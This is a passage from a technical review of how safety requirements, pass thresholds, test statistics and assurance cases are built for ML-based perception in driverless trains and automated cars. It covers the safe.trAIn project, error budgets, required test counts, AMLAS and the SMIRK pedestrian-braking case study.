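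The requirements for the process are qualitative. Annotators must follow written guidelines, which settle questions such as whether "track" means only the metal rails, and take a test on them. The study suggests adapting the procedures behind well-known image collections such as ImageNet and COCO, and having someone other than the annotator review the labels. If software produces the labels, the team evaluates the software against the same rules. Passing the test shows that annotators know the guidelines, but they can still make mistakes, so someone also has to check the labels.

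Nobody can check every label by hand, so inspectors review more than x% of them and correct the errors they find. Schnitzer and colleagues accept as sufficient evidence a report proving that this share was reviewed. But suppose inspectors review a random 10% of the labels and find that half of those are wrong. They correct the errors and meet the requirement, although about half of the other 90% are probably wrong too. The team could address this by also limiting the share of errors allowed in the sample.

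The sensitivity analysis is an experiment to find out how much label errors matter. The team takes a dataset with accurate labels and makes a copy in which it deliberately spoils some of them. It trains one model on each version, then tests both on separate images with accurate labels. The requirement is:

|PI(model trained on accurate labels) − PI(model trained on spoiled labels)| ≤ ε

Because the team introduces the errors itself, it can study one type at a time. However, it tests two stand-in models instead of the detector that will run on the train. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge this and say the stand-ins need the same training setup as the detector, including its architecture and starting weights. Even then, the result applies only to the kind and amount of error the team introduced. The requirements do not link these to the errors that inspectors find in the real dataset. A team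 could make that link by first measuring the real errors, then reproducing them in the experiment.

Confident learning is a family of techniques for finding bad labels automatically. It uses a separate model to estimate how the given labels relate to the true ones. If that model is confident that a pixel shows track but the annotator marked it as background, the label is suspicious. Each image gets a score, and a person has to revise or remove every image below a threshold. Schnitzer and colleagues note that the results depend on which separate model is used.

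Confident learning works best on inconsistent labels. If every annotator marked only the rails, the separate model would probably learn to do the same and flag no errors. The technique may therefore miss the systematic errors that worry the researchers most, so the team depends on good guidelines and on inspectors who question them.

In the safe.trAIn project, Siemens Mobility and its parent company, Siemens, developed a labelling process with manual and automatic checks. Meller and colleagues say that Siemens Mobility also uses the process outside the project.

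### Synthetic data

Trains rarely meet dangerous obstacles, so developers have few real images of the situations that matter most. They can add simulated scenes, altered photographs or images from generative AI, but a model may behave differently on these than on real images. Researchers call this difference the reality gap. The first requirement in the study limits its effect on performance:

|PI(real) − PI(synthetic)| ≤ ε

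Consider two detectors, again with invented scores and with ε set at 0.05:

| Detector | PI on real images | PI on synthetic images | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.01 | Pass |
| B | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.07 | Fail |

Detector A passes although it is much worse on real images. The criterion is still useful because a small difference suggests that synthetic tests predict real performance. But it does not show that the performance is good, so the team also needs a minimum score on real images. The sensitivity analysis has the same problem, since two equally poor models would pass.

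The comparison is also easy to distort. If most real images show sunny days and most synthetic ones show fog, the difference in scores may come from the weather. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore want the datasets to match in conditions such as weather and to contain enough images for a statistically significant result.

They also conclude that performance alone is not enough, because the result depends so heavily on the choice of images. They add a comparison of activations, the values that a network's neurons produce while it processes an image. The team records the activations in chosen layers for the real and the synthetic images, and calculates a distance Δ between the two distributions:

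Δ(activations on real images, activations on synthetic images) ≤ ε

If the distance is too large, the team treats the synthetic data as questionable, even when the performance scores match. This is a sensible second check, but the distance is hard to interpret. A large distance could come from something harmless, such as image grain, and a small one in the chosen layers does not rule out a larger one in other layers.

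Both comparisons need real images, which are scarce in the situations where developers use synthetic ones. Good agreement on empty track would be weak evidence that a simulated person on the track resembles a real one. The project partly addressed this shortage by recording staged scenes with dummy people and cars at a railway site in Berlin.

Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) report in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* that safe.trAIn still could not show that it had the reality gap under control. They knew of no publication that had sufficiently shown this for any system.

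### Robustness

Schnitzer and colleagues divide robustness into resistance to deliberate attacks and resistance to natural disturbances. An attacker might alter individual pixels or place a misleading pattern in the scene. They exclude such attacks from their study and require a team with safety, AI and domain expertise to approve a written argument for the exclusion.

The argument is that the project's risk analysis found it extremely unlikely that anyone would craft such an attack on the train, and that researchers disagree about whether testing and training against attacks does much good. The first point is relevant, although an assessor would want to see the risk analysis. The second is weaker, because an attack is no less dangerous when defences against it work poorly. Meller and colleagues, writing about the same project, list resistance to attacks among the things that AI in safety-critical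 uses must achieve.

For natural disturbances, the team derives a list of conditions, such as difficult light or partly hidden objects, from the operational design domain (ODD). It then creates a set of test images for each condition, usually by altering real ones. Changing the brightness and contrast, for example, can imitate different lighting. If Dᵢ is the set for condition i, and vᵢ is the minimum score for that condition, the requirement is:

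PI(Dᵢ) ≥ vᵢ for every condition i

Requiring a minimum level of performance in each condition is stronger than limiting the differences between conditions. A detector that performs equally badly in every condition fails this requirement, and good results in sunshine cannot make up for bad results in fog. The minimum can vary between conditions, depending on how likely and how severe each one is.

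It also depends on several other rows of the table. The altered images have to resemble real fog or real dirt, so the reality gap applies here too. The labels have to be correct, and the ODD has to be complete enough to yield the right conditions. Schnitzer and colleagues assume that the ODD is properly defined and refer to separate work on how to argue that it is. Since the project never managed to show that its synthetic data was good enough, robustness scores from altered images deserve some caution.

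Testing each condition separately can also miss failures that occur only when conditions combine. A detector might work in rain, in darkness or with a dirty lens, but fail when all three occur together. The requirement covers this combination only if the team lists it as a condition.

The list of conditions may be incomplete, so the team also searches for unknown conditions that reduce performance, a search the researchers call counterfactual analysis. The detector must reach a minimum score on the images the team collects from this search.

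This requirement does not quite fit its goal, which is that the search has revealed no unknown weaknesses, because the score depends on how hard the team looked. A team that searched superficially could pass with easy images, yet know less about its detector than a team that searched thoroughly, found difficult images and failed. A requirement for the search itself, such as which kinds of change the team must try, would make a pass more informative.

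### Numbers and judgement

Three of the ten requirements are qualitative: those for the labelling guidelines, the annotator test and the exclusion of attacks. Such a requirement can still have a yes-or-no check, because anyone can see whether the experts signed. Their signatures show that they agreed with the argument, but they may all have made the same mistake, especially if they work for the same company.

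The quantitative requirements also depend on judgement, because people choose the metric, the test images and the threshold. The study gives all its thresholds as letters instead of values. Some metrics do not produce a number to compare with a threshold. Zeller and Schnitzer give the example of QI², a data-quality tool that produces three-dimensional histograms, which experts have to interpret.

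In practice, requirements differ in how easily an assessor can repeat the check. An assessor with access to the model and the images can rerun a robustness test and compare the scores. To check the decision to exclude attacks, the assessor has to read the reasons and perhaps ask other experts. But a requirement that is easy to check can still be a poor one. For example, anyone can confirm that inspectors reviewed 10% of the labels, but that does not show that the labels are accurate.

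### What decomposition can lose

Schnitzer and colleagues warn that information can get lost when a team breaks a hazard into goals, so the team may meet every goal without covering the whole hazard. They point out that every top-down argument has this problem. They deliberately give no general rules for breaking down a hazard, because the process depends too much on the product.

The track detector shows two ways that part of a hazard or goal can be lost in turning it into a checkable requirement. The list of weather and lighting conditions may leave out part of the hazard, such as combinations of those conditions. At a later step, a metric may capture only part of a goal. For example, the goal that the model should perceive real and synthetic images similarly became a distance between activations in a few layers, which is only part of what "perceive" means.

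In conventional software, an engineer can trace a requirement to the code that implements it, which makes some losses visible. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, explain that this fails for a neural network because its behaviour comes from many parameters set in training, and nobody can say which of them implement a requirement such as "find the track in fog".

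As a partial remedy, Thomas and Conrad recommend an earlier proposal to divide the ODD into many small parts, or micro-ODDs, such as a straight single track at dusk in light rain. The team writes a requirement for each part and checks that the training data represents that part and that the model performs well in it. This would catch some of the combinations of conditions that separate tests miss, but the number of parts grows quickly. Five kinds of light, six kinds of weather and four track layouts already make 120. Thomas and Conrad also expect that most safety-critical uses will need further safeguards around the model, such as a second detector that works differently.

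Schnitzer and colleagues concede that even a complete decomposition would not yield the probability that the train causes harm. According to Meller and colleagues, the project did set a target for the whole system, which may miss at most 1% of the dangerous obstacles it meets. That rate cannot be calculated from the track detector's IoU. A mean IoU of 0.9 could come from small errors at the track's edges in every image, or from perfect detection in nine images and a complete miss in the tenth, which is far more dangerous.

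In a presentation slide, safe.trAIn (2025) contrasts safety requirements, which do not depend on the technology, with machine learning metrics and thresholds, and asks, "Is this really 'evidence'? For what?" Schnitzer and colleagues answer only part of that question. They see their method as one component of a safety case, which increases confidence that a team has managed the AI-specific problems. They do not claim that the track detector's metrics are sufficient to rule out the three hazards.

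### From three hazards to twenty-two

The 2024 study covers three hazards and one component. According to its abstract, the case study demonstrates the method's "practicality and effectiveness", but the study reports no scores or pass/fail results. It shows that a team can write requirements of this kind, but not whether the track detector would meet them or whether a train developed this way would be safer.

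Zeller and Schnitzer later applied the method to the train's obstacle detection as a whole, using a slightly modified list of 22 hazards. Their conclusions fall into four groups:

| Conclusion | AI hazards |
|---|---|
| Suitable metrics or tests exist | Data bias, wrong labels, insufficient data representation, data splitting, over- and underfitting, lack of explainability, lack of robustness, hardware issues, operational data issues |
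| Reviews, documentation or established engineering practice can address it | ODD specification, performance planning, development documentation, transparency, data source, data understanding, model design, software integration |
| The project could not show that it was under control | Synthetic data, corner cases, uncertainty, data drift |
| Not relevant to the train | Concept drift |

The researchers could name a suitable approach for 17 of the 22 hazards. This helps with planning, but it is weaker than evidence that the train met the requirements, and the paper gives no thresholds or scores.

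The four unresolved hazards have different causes. The project lacked methods for finding corner cases within the ODD and for reliably recognising unfamiliar scenes during operation. Meller and colleagues describe how the project designed its detection system to estimate uncertainty and pass it on from the sensors to the combined result. But according to Zeller and Schnitzer, the project did not address how to demonstrate that the different kinds of uncertainty were under control. Methods for detecting data drift exist in the literature, but nobody had applied them to the train. Several of these gaps concern rare or unfamiliar situations, where a driverless train most needs to be reliable.

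Zeller and Schnitzer's reason for dismissing concept drift is open to question. They assume that obstacles will not change much, since people will not evolve during the lifetime of a train. But the correct answer for an input can change even if people look the same. The project also had to detect "large" objects, which meant defining "large". If a railway later changed that definition, the same image could require a different response.

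The project also developed a GSN safety case based on the method, with researchers at Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, leading the work. Schnitzer and colleagues had left the method's use with GSN to future work. Meller and colleagues report that the partners implemented 20 metrics and, for the track detector and one other component, set thresholds and generated validation reports automatically. Their account of these reports omits the scores.

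In another rail project, on automatic train inspection, the German long-distance operator DB Fernverkehr takes a similar approach (Europe's Rail, 2025). Its team builds a separate GSN tree for each group of AI hazards in the project's hazard log, with safety measures at the ends of the branches.

Independent assessors from three TÜV companies reviewed the work in safe.trAIn. The partners had never planned a complete safety case, only one detailed enough to show how the argument would work. Röhrig (2025), in *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, the project report from the testing company TÜV Rheinland, says that the assessment started late because test data was missing, and that the final safety case arrived only towards the end of the project. The assessors found the general approach plausible and easy to follow, but had reservations because the system was still a prototype.

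## How are pass thresholds set, and how much testing do they need?

Schnitzer and colleagues leave the thresholds for the track detector to a team of experts and do not describe how the team should derive them. ISO/PAS 8800, the guidance on AI in road vehicles, does not explain this either. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* that it assumes someone has already broken down the tolerable risk of the whole vehicle into targets for its AI components. The SOTIF standard, ISO 21448, suggests such a breakdown for highly automated cars, but they consider it vague about how to do it.

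The framework comes from the development of BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h and lets the driver look away from the road. The numbers in its worked examples are simplified and do not describe the real car.

### From tolerable harm to an error budget

Werling and colleagues use a criterion called positive risk balance, which requires an automated car to cause less harm than people would in the same kind of driving. In their example, accident statistics show 140 severe and 10 fatal injuries in a billion hours of manual driving. The automated car must therefore cause fewer than 10⁻⁸ fatal injuries per hour, or one in 100 million hours, with an added safety margin. The developers divide this rate among the dangerous scenarios they have identified, giving each scenario its own limit.

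In one scenario, the car in front steers around a vehicle that has stopped partly in the lane. The automated car has to notice the obstacle and brake. The expected harm is a product:

injuries per hour = scenarios per hour × chance that the system fails × chance of a collision × chance of injury

Dividing the tolerable injury rate by the other three factors gives the highest failure rate the system may have.

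| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Tolerable fatal injuries from this scenario | 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Exposure to the scenario | 0.02 per hour (once in 50 hours) |
| Chance of a collision if the system fails | 1 |
| Chance that the collision is fatal | 0.1 |
| Error budget for the whole system | 10⁻⁹ ÷ (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Error budget for each of three sensors | √(5 × 10⁻⁷ ÷ 3) ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴ |

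The system is allowed to fail in 1 of 2 million encounters, which is too rare to test directly. Werling and colleagues therefore use a camera, a radar and a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), each with its own neural network. The car brakes if at least two of the three detect the obstacle, so it still brakes if only one misses. If each sensor independently misses with probability p, the probability that at least two miss is about 3p². The last row of the table extends the published example by applying this rule to three equally good sensors.

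Redundancy has the largest effect on each sensor's budget. With a single sensor, the budget would be about 800 times stricter. If the scenario were ten times rarer, the budget for each of the three sensors would loosen only about threefold.

This gain depends on the sensors failing independently. If a shared cause made two of them fail together in one encounter in a million, those failures alone would be twice the budget for the whole system, however good the sensors are otherwise. Such causes are plausible, since radar and lidar can both have trouble telling a stationary object from the background.

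Werling and colleagues therefore model the shared influences and simulate the scenario 100,000 times. In their example, this scenario alone produces about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ severe or fatal injuries per hour, about seven times the rate for human drivers across all scenarios. The car's speed matters most, because at higher speeds the sensors detect the obstacle later and the car needs more distance to stop. More accurate vehicle control would hardly help. The remedy is to limit how much faster the car may go than the traffic in the next lane, which requires no change to the neural networks.

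According to Werling and colleagues, restricting the product in this way usually reduces risk more than anything else. It can also make the target stricter, because people have fewer accidents in easy conditions too.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives a threshold for an aircraft system that relies on repeated images instead of several sensors. The system uses a camera to detect "No Entry" signs while the aircraft taxis, and it alerts the pilots. A missing alert has only minor consequences because the pilots also look for the signs, so aviation guidance tolerates one failure in 1,000 flight hours. Once this allowance is divided among the possible causes, the system can miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. It receives 12 images of each sign and needs to detect the sign in at least 6. If the images fail independently, the network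 can miss the sign in 10% of them and stay within the limit, because the chance of seven or more misses is then about 0.5 in 10,000.

But consecutive images are not independent. In the extreme case where all 12 fail together, for example because of glare, a 10% miss rate per image means the system misses 10% of the signs, 500 times the tolerable rate. Pai acknowledges the dependence and accepts the calculation for setting requirements, but not for verifying them. Developers have to test the system on real image sequences. The result for whole taxi operations then matters more than the miss rate per image, which cannot guarantee that result.

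### The number of tests

Suppose a component may fail in at most 1 of 1,000 cases, so p = 0.001. If its true failure rate is exactly p, it will get through n independent tests without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The team wants this chance of an undeserved pass to be no higher than α, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α, and therefore n ≥ ln(α) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001, n is 2,995 tests. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a paper on software that reads financial documents, gives the same figure. When p is small, n is roughly 3 ÷ p.

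| Highest tolerable failure rate | Failure-free tests for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 |
| 0.0004 (each sensor in the car example) | 7,488 |
| 0.0000005 (the whole system in the car example) | about 6 million |

Werling and colleagues give a lower figure for the last row, about 2 million, because they estimate the failure rate as (failures + 1) ÷ (tests + 2), which is an average over the plausible rates and not an upper limit. By the formula above, 2 million failure-free tests give only about 63% confidence.

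The same reasoning applies to failures per hour or per kilometre. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula from ISO 21448, which divides −ln(α) by the tolerable rate to get the required failure-free distance. To show with 95% confidence (α = 0.05) that a car causes fewer than 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ severe or fatal injuries per hour, the human rate in the BMW example, testers would need about 20 million hours of driving without such an injury. Developers therefore want targets for components, which they can test separately.

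ISO 21448 does not prescribe a confidence level. Its example uses 67%, and raising that to 99% more than quadruples the required test distance. Betschinske and colleagues warn that a developer who lowers the confidence level without a good reason may appear negligent.

A confidence of 95% means that a component just outside the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean that a component that passed is 95% likely to be good enough. Even a component that fails in 1 of 2,000 cases, half the tolerable rate, has only about a 22% chance of passing all 2,995 tests. Developers therefore need either a component much better than the threshold or a longer test that allows some failures. If they decide in advance to allow one failure, they need about 4,700 tests.

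Developers cannot decide to extend a test after seeing it fail. Betschinske and colleagues explain that this gives an inadequate system another chance to pass by luck, so the stated confidence no longer holds. Sequential tests, which have stopping rules for checking results during the test, avoid this problem. But they rarely shorten the minimum test unless developers accept that many good systems will fail.

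When a threshold tolerates many failures, a team has to estimate the failure rate instead of waiting for the first failure. For the runway signs, Pai calculates that 26,393 independent images would be enough to estimate the network's error rate to within 1.2 percentage points with 99.9% confidence. The figure is cautious because the formula makes no assumption about how the errors are distributed.

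### Several operating conditions

A train may have to meet the 0.001 limit in each of six conditions, such as fog, snow and darkness. If the team calculates a separate 95% limit for each, it cannot claim 95% confidence that all six hold. The Bonferroni correction solves this by dividing the permitted error among the conditions. Each condition then has α = 0.05 ÷ 6 and needs 4,786 failure-free tests, which makes nearly 29,000 tests in total.

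The team needs the correction if it wants to release the train for whichever conditions pass, because testing six conditions gives an inadequate detector six chances to pass by luck. If a single failed condition blocks the whole release, the correction is unnecessary, because a detector that is inadequate in fog would have to pass the fog test, and its chance of doing so with 2,995 tests is at most 5%. A team should therefore choose the release rule before it calculates the number of tests.

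Results from one condition may not hold in another. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, studied lidar detectors that discard their most uncertain detections to keep the share of wrong ones below a limit. When they took a cut-off that met the limit at close range or in clear weather and applied it unchanged at long range or in rain, the share of wrong detections could exceed the limit. They conclude that meeting the limit in one condition counts as evidence for another only after a test there.

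### Tests that count for less

The formula counts independent tests. A camera taking ten images per second produces 3,000 in five minutes, but if they all come from one fog bank, they are closer to a single test than to 3,000. Farooq et al. (2026), in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, therefore calculate their main scores per recording, not per frame. They had only 86 unsafe events for each setup they analysed, far fewer than the number of frames.

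Counting each whole recording, rather than each frame, as one independent sample can leave a team with very little evidence. When Patel and Jung counted this way, neither of the two public driving datasets they used, KITTI and nuScenes, contained enough data to show whether a detector met any of their limits. The failures they found at long range and in rain appear only when they count frames as independent, so those results are less certain than they look.

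Reusing test data makes it more likely that an inadequate system will pass. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a detector, all slightly below the required performance, and each has a 5% chance of passing. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 64%. That chance rises further if developers study the failures and adapt the next version to the same test images. Werling and colleagues recommend keeping the validation data separate and restricting the developers' access to it.

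Even many independent tests can mislead if the mix of cases doesn't match the mix in real use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a program that correctly recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%. Both testers could have obtained this figure by weighting their results for cats and dogs by the real proportions.

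Wiesbrock proposes doing the same for a train by describing its ODD together with the probability of each condition. The team can then draw representative test cases or reweight existing results. This is more transparent than collecting as many images as possible, but the result depends on how accurate the assumed probabilities are. Those for rare obstacles are the hardest to know.

Reweighting also lets testers examine rare dangers more often than they occur. In importance sampling, testers choose difficult cases and then give each a lower weight to correct for its excess frequency. Researchers use this method in simulations, but Betschinske and colleagues found no study that had applied it to road tests, where a route has too many relevant properties to model easily. They reviewed ten ways to reduce road testing and concluded that none could fully replace it.

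All these calculations assume a constant failure rate. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) warns that this may not hold after a software update or a change in the environment.

### Scores that hide dangerous errors

Suppose a detector meets 9,900 obstacles in clear weather and 100 in fog, and misses five in each group. It misses 5% of obstacles in fog, even though its overall miss rate of 0.1% looks acceptable. A separate threshold for each condition would reveal this. It would also show how limited the evidence for fog is, because even 100 tests without a miss would only support a claim that the miss rate in fog is below about 3%.

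A threshold on the wrong metric can also reward unsafe behaviour. In Patel and Jung's study, the detector could meet its limit on wrong detections by discarding anything uncertain. Some cut-offs that met the limit in a new condition also rejected most of the correct detections, so the vehicle's planning software would never receive those detections of real cars. A common summary score, which measures how well the uncertainty values separate correct from wrong detections, did not fall in rain even where the cut-off no longer met its limit. Patel and Jung recommend reporting the share of correct detections kept, alongside the main result.

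Misses also differ in severity. Werling and colleagues record the distance at which each sensor detects the obstacle, because a simple pass or fail would treat a slightly late detection as a total failure. They then calculate the collision speed. For a car travelling at 60 km/h that brakes at 7 m/s², their formula gives the following results, leaving out the reaction time:

| Distance at which braking starts | Collision speed |
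|---|---|
| 20 m | The car stops in time |
| 18 m | 18 km/h |
| 10 m | 42 km/h |
| The car does not brake | 60 km/h |

Injury statistics give the probability of harm at each of these speeds, so a detection 10 metres too late counts for much more than one 2 metres too late. This metric is more closely related to the safety claim than the share of obstacles detected, but it requires more assumptions, here about the brakes, the weight of the other vehicle and the people inside.

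### Integrity levels for AI measures

For software, conventional standards avoid much of this calculation by using tables of measures for each safety integrity level. Adler and Klaes object to similar tables for AI because the standards give no figures for how effective software measures are, including tests that run every branch of a program. According to Werling and colleagues, the standards omit these figures and rely on measures that worked in past projects because there is no broadly accepted statistical method for validating software reliability.

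The levels also rank risk differently from one standard to another. In the blocked-lane scenario, the system is allowed 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour (0.02 × 5 × 10⁻⁷). In IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, that rate is the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4, the two strictest levels. ISO 26262 instead uses tables of exposure, controllability and severity, from which Werling and colleagues arrive at ASIL B, the second lowest of its four levels. The two scales do not correspond exactly, but an AI measure assigned to "high" levels could be compulsory under one standard and not the other.

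ISO 26262 also allows lower levels for redundant components, but only if each component could meet the safety requirement alone. A camera that sometimes misses obstacles cannot do so, so each sensor in the example keeps ASIL B, even though voting makes a single sensor's errors much less dangerous.

A table still has practical advantages. Adler and Klaes concede that checklists require less reasoning and can be faster and cheaper than an individual argument. Few people know both safety engineering and data science well, and different auditors may reach different conclusions about the same argument. A table would at least keep small manufacturers from overlooking established measures. ISO/PAS 8800 does not currently vary its methods by integrity level, so it gives no guidance on how much more work a dangerous application needs.

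Werling and colleagues would keep the levels but link them to explicit failure rates, as IEC 61508 does. Aviation currently uses numerical failure targets for hardware and levels of development rigour for software, and Pai expects regulators to require both for machine learning.

Adler and Klaes want developers to support two claims about a learned model, that its dangerous failures have been reduced as far as reasonably practicable and that the remaining failure rate meets a target. A table of measures by level could help support the first claim, but it cannot show that the failure rate meets the target. For that, developers need an error budget and enough independent tests.

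## How is the evidence from each stage assembled into an assurance case?

A test result supports a safety claim only through an argument, and someone has to build that argument as the evidence comes in. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) presents a method from the University of York that divides this work into six stages alongside development. In each stage, the team produces artefacts (documents, datasets and test results) and uses them to complete one part of a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN).

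Each part starts as an argument pattern, a GSN diagram with blanks. The top goal reads "{ML component} satisfies its allocated system safety requirements in the defined environment", and the team replaces the bracketed words with its detector's name. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the method, warns that copying an argument from another product can be dangerous. A pattern reduces this risk by marking the parts that the team has to supply.

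AMLAS covers only the machine learning (ML) component, and mainly models that learn from labelled examples before release.

### The six stages

| Stage | Inputs | Activities | Main artefacts | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Decide which safety requirements the component has to meet | Safety requirements for the component | The component meets these requirements in the defined environment |
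| 2. Safety requirements | Safety requirements for the component | Translate them into requirements for a model, and validate the translation | ML safety requirements; validation results | The developed model satisfies the component's safety requirements |
| 3. Data management | ML safety requirements | Specify, generate and validate the data | Data requirements and their justification; three datasets; a data generation log; validation results | The data is sufficient to develop and verify the model |
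| 4. Model learning | ML safety requirements; development and internal test data | Train candidate models, test them and choose one | Development log; the model; internal test results | The development of the model is sufficient |
| 5. Model verification | ML safety requirements; the model; verification data | Test the model independently of its developers, and prove properties mathematically where possible | Verification log and results | The model satisfies each ML safety requirement |
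| 6. Deployment | System safety requirements; system and environment descriptions; the model; operational scenarios | Integrate the model and test the system | Log of erroneous behaviour; integration test results | The deployed component still satisfies the system safety requirements |

The 2021 version has 34 artefacts, including the patterns and the completed arguments. If one stage fails, the team may have to return to any earlier stage.

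Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a road sign detector for a self-driving car. The hazard identified in scoping is that the car drives past a stop sign. The team uses the camera's frame rate, the car's speed and its braking distance to work out that the detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it. The detector must also report nonexistent signs in fewer than 1% of frames and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. These requirements would apply whatever technology the detector used, and they can be looser if another component provides a backup. Hawkins and colleagues want the team to consider the people involved too, including their tendency to rely too much on the system.

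The top claim depends on the assumption that the product's hazard analysis led to the right requirements. AMLAS includes this assumption in the diagram but leaves the evidence for it to the safety case for the whole product.

In the next stage, the team combines the three requirements into one. The detector must reach a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90 across specified ranges of rain, fog, glare, daylight, obstruction and damage to the sign. mAP is a score between 0 and 1 that combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are right and how well its boxes fit the signs.

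The mAP requirement replaces three limits with one number, so the team has to show that it still covers all three. For safety, the team needs to show that a detector that violates the 1.2-metre limit also fails the mAP requirement. Paterson and colleagues propose showing the converse, that a box too inaccurate for the mAP limit also violates the 1.2-metre limit. That would only show that the mAP limit is not needlessly strict.

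The data stage relies on an earlier survey by York researchers and a colleague from the British defence laboratory Dstl. Ashmore and colleagues list desiderata, or desirable properties, for what each stage produces. Data should be:

- **Relevant**, meaning that it matches the intended use. The images in the example come from Germany, so the team removes signs that do not exist on British roads.
- **Complete**, meaning that it covers the conditions of use in suitable combinations. The six conditions in the example have 1,728 combinations, and the team needs samples of every viable one. It has too few images of heavy rain and adds synthetic ones.
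- **Balanced**, meaning that each class has enough examples. The team merges rare wildlife warnings into one class and discards some of the many speed limit signs.
- **Accurate**, meaning that measurements and labels are correct. Annotators must draw a box around the whole stop sign even if a branch hides part of it.

Ashmore and colleagues treat relevance as a validation question and the other properties as verification questions. Completeness is probably the hardest to show, because it extends to faults elsewhere in the system and to attacks. For example, the data should cover not only a fly on the camera lens, which is part of the normal environment, but also a cracked lens, which is a system failure.

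The claim for this stage is only that the data makes a good model possible, because good data cannot guarantee one. The team divides the data into a development set, an internal test set for the developers and a verification set that they never see.

Ashmore and colleagues list four more properties for models: performance, robustness, reusability and interpretability. AMLAS makes performance and robustness compulsory requirements in stage 2. Reusability and interpretability mostly affect the developers' choices, which they record in a log with their reasons. In the example, the developers start from a network trained for an autonomous truck. This saves computing time, but Ashmore and colleagues warn that a reused network can carry over its faults. If several candidates meet the requirements, the developers choose the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections.

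The verification data should be realistic but difficult, with images such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. It need not be balanced. To supplement the tests, software can sometimes prove mathematically that fog below a certain level will not change the classification of a given image in the set. But such methods do not yet scale to many of the networks that industry uses, and the proof covers only the images in the set.

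Deployment can invalidate earlier verification results. If the car's computer needs a compressed model, the team has to repeat the verification tests on that hardware. The 2025 version, which has 36 artefacts, expands the deployment stage by replacing the log of erroneous behaviour with a log of deployment assumptions and adding a check of the hardware and software platform.

### SMIRK, a complete published case

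The stop sign example has no real test results. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) provides all 34 artefacts for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians and exists only in a driving simulator. The team, from Swedish research and industry, did not help develop AMLAS and published SMIRK's code, data and safety case.

SMIRK's operational design domain (ODD) is deliberately small. It covers a rural road in clear daylight with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian, and a top speed of 70 km/h. When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network, the anomaly detector, checks whether the image resembles the training data by compressing and reconstructing it. A large reconstruction error suggests that the image is unlike the training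 data, and SMIRK then leaves the braking to the driver.

The hazard analysis found two system hazards, missing a pedestrian and "ghost braking", which is emergency braking for something that is not a pedestrian. Ghost braking can be fatal, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. The safety case traces it as follows:

| Link | Content |
|---|---|
| System safety requirement | Brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
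| ML safety requirement | Reject false detections on input unlike the training data |
| Performance requirement | At most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 metres |
| Dataset specification | Include non-pedestrian objects of types that may appear in the ODD |
| Dataset | Five shapes in 100 scenarios, alongside eight human figures in 4,928 |
| Test result | 0.21% for the pedestrian network alone, 0.015% with the anomaly detector |
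| Claim | The component meets its safety requirements in the ODD |

The developers trained the network with cylinders, tested it internally with spheres and cones, and left cubes and pyramids for the verification team. The human figures also differ between the datasets. This makes the test harder than one that reuses familiar objects. Engineers from a different company, who had not worked on the model, led the verification, with these results:

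| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Correct detections, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone exceeds the limit on false positives, as it did in the internal test, where the rate was 0.42%. Borg and colleagues therefore evaluate it together with the anomaly detector. This is legitimate because the requirement applies to the whole pedestrian recognition component and they had planned the detector from the start. The detector rejected every shape. Most of the remaining false positives were distant children whom the network had found but enclosed in a badly fitting box, and braking for them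 would be correct.

The low rate also depends on the mix of images. In the internal test, only about 4,100 of the 105,588 images within 80 metres show no pedestrian. The network produced 444 false positives, nearly all of them on cones and spheres, so it was wrong in roughly a tenth of the images without a pedestrian. A test set with more of these objects would have given a much higher rate per image.

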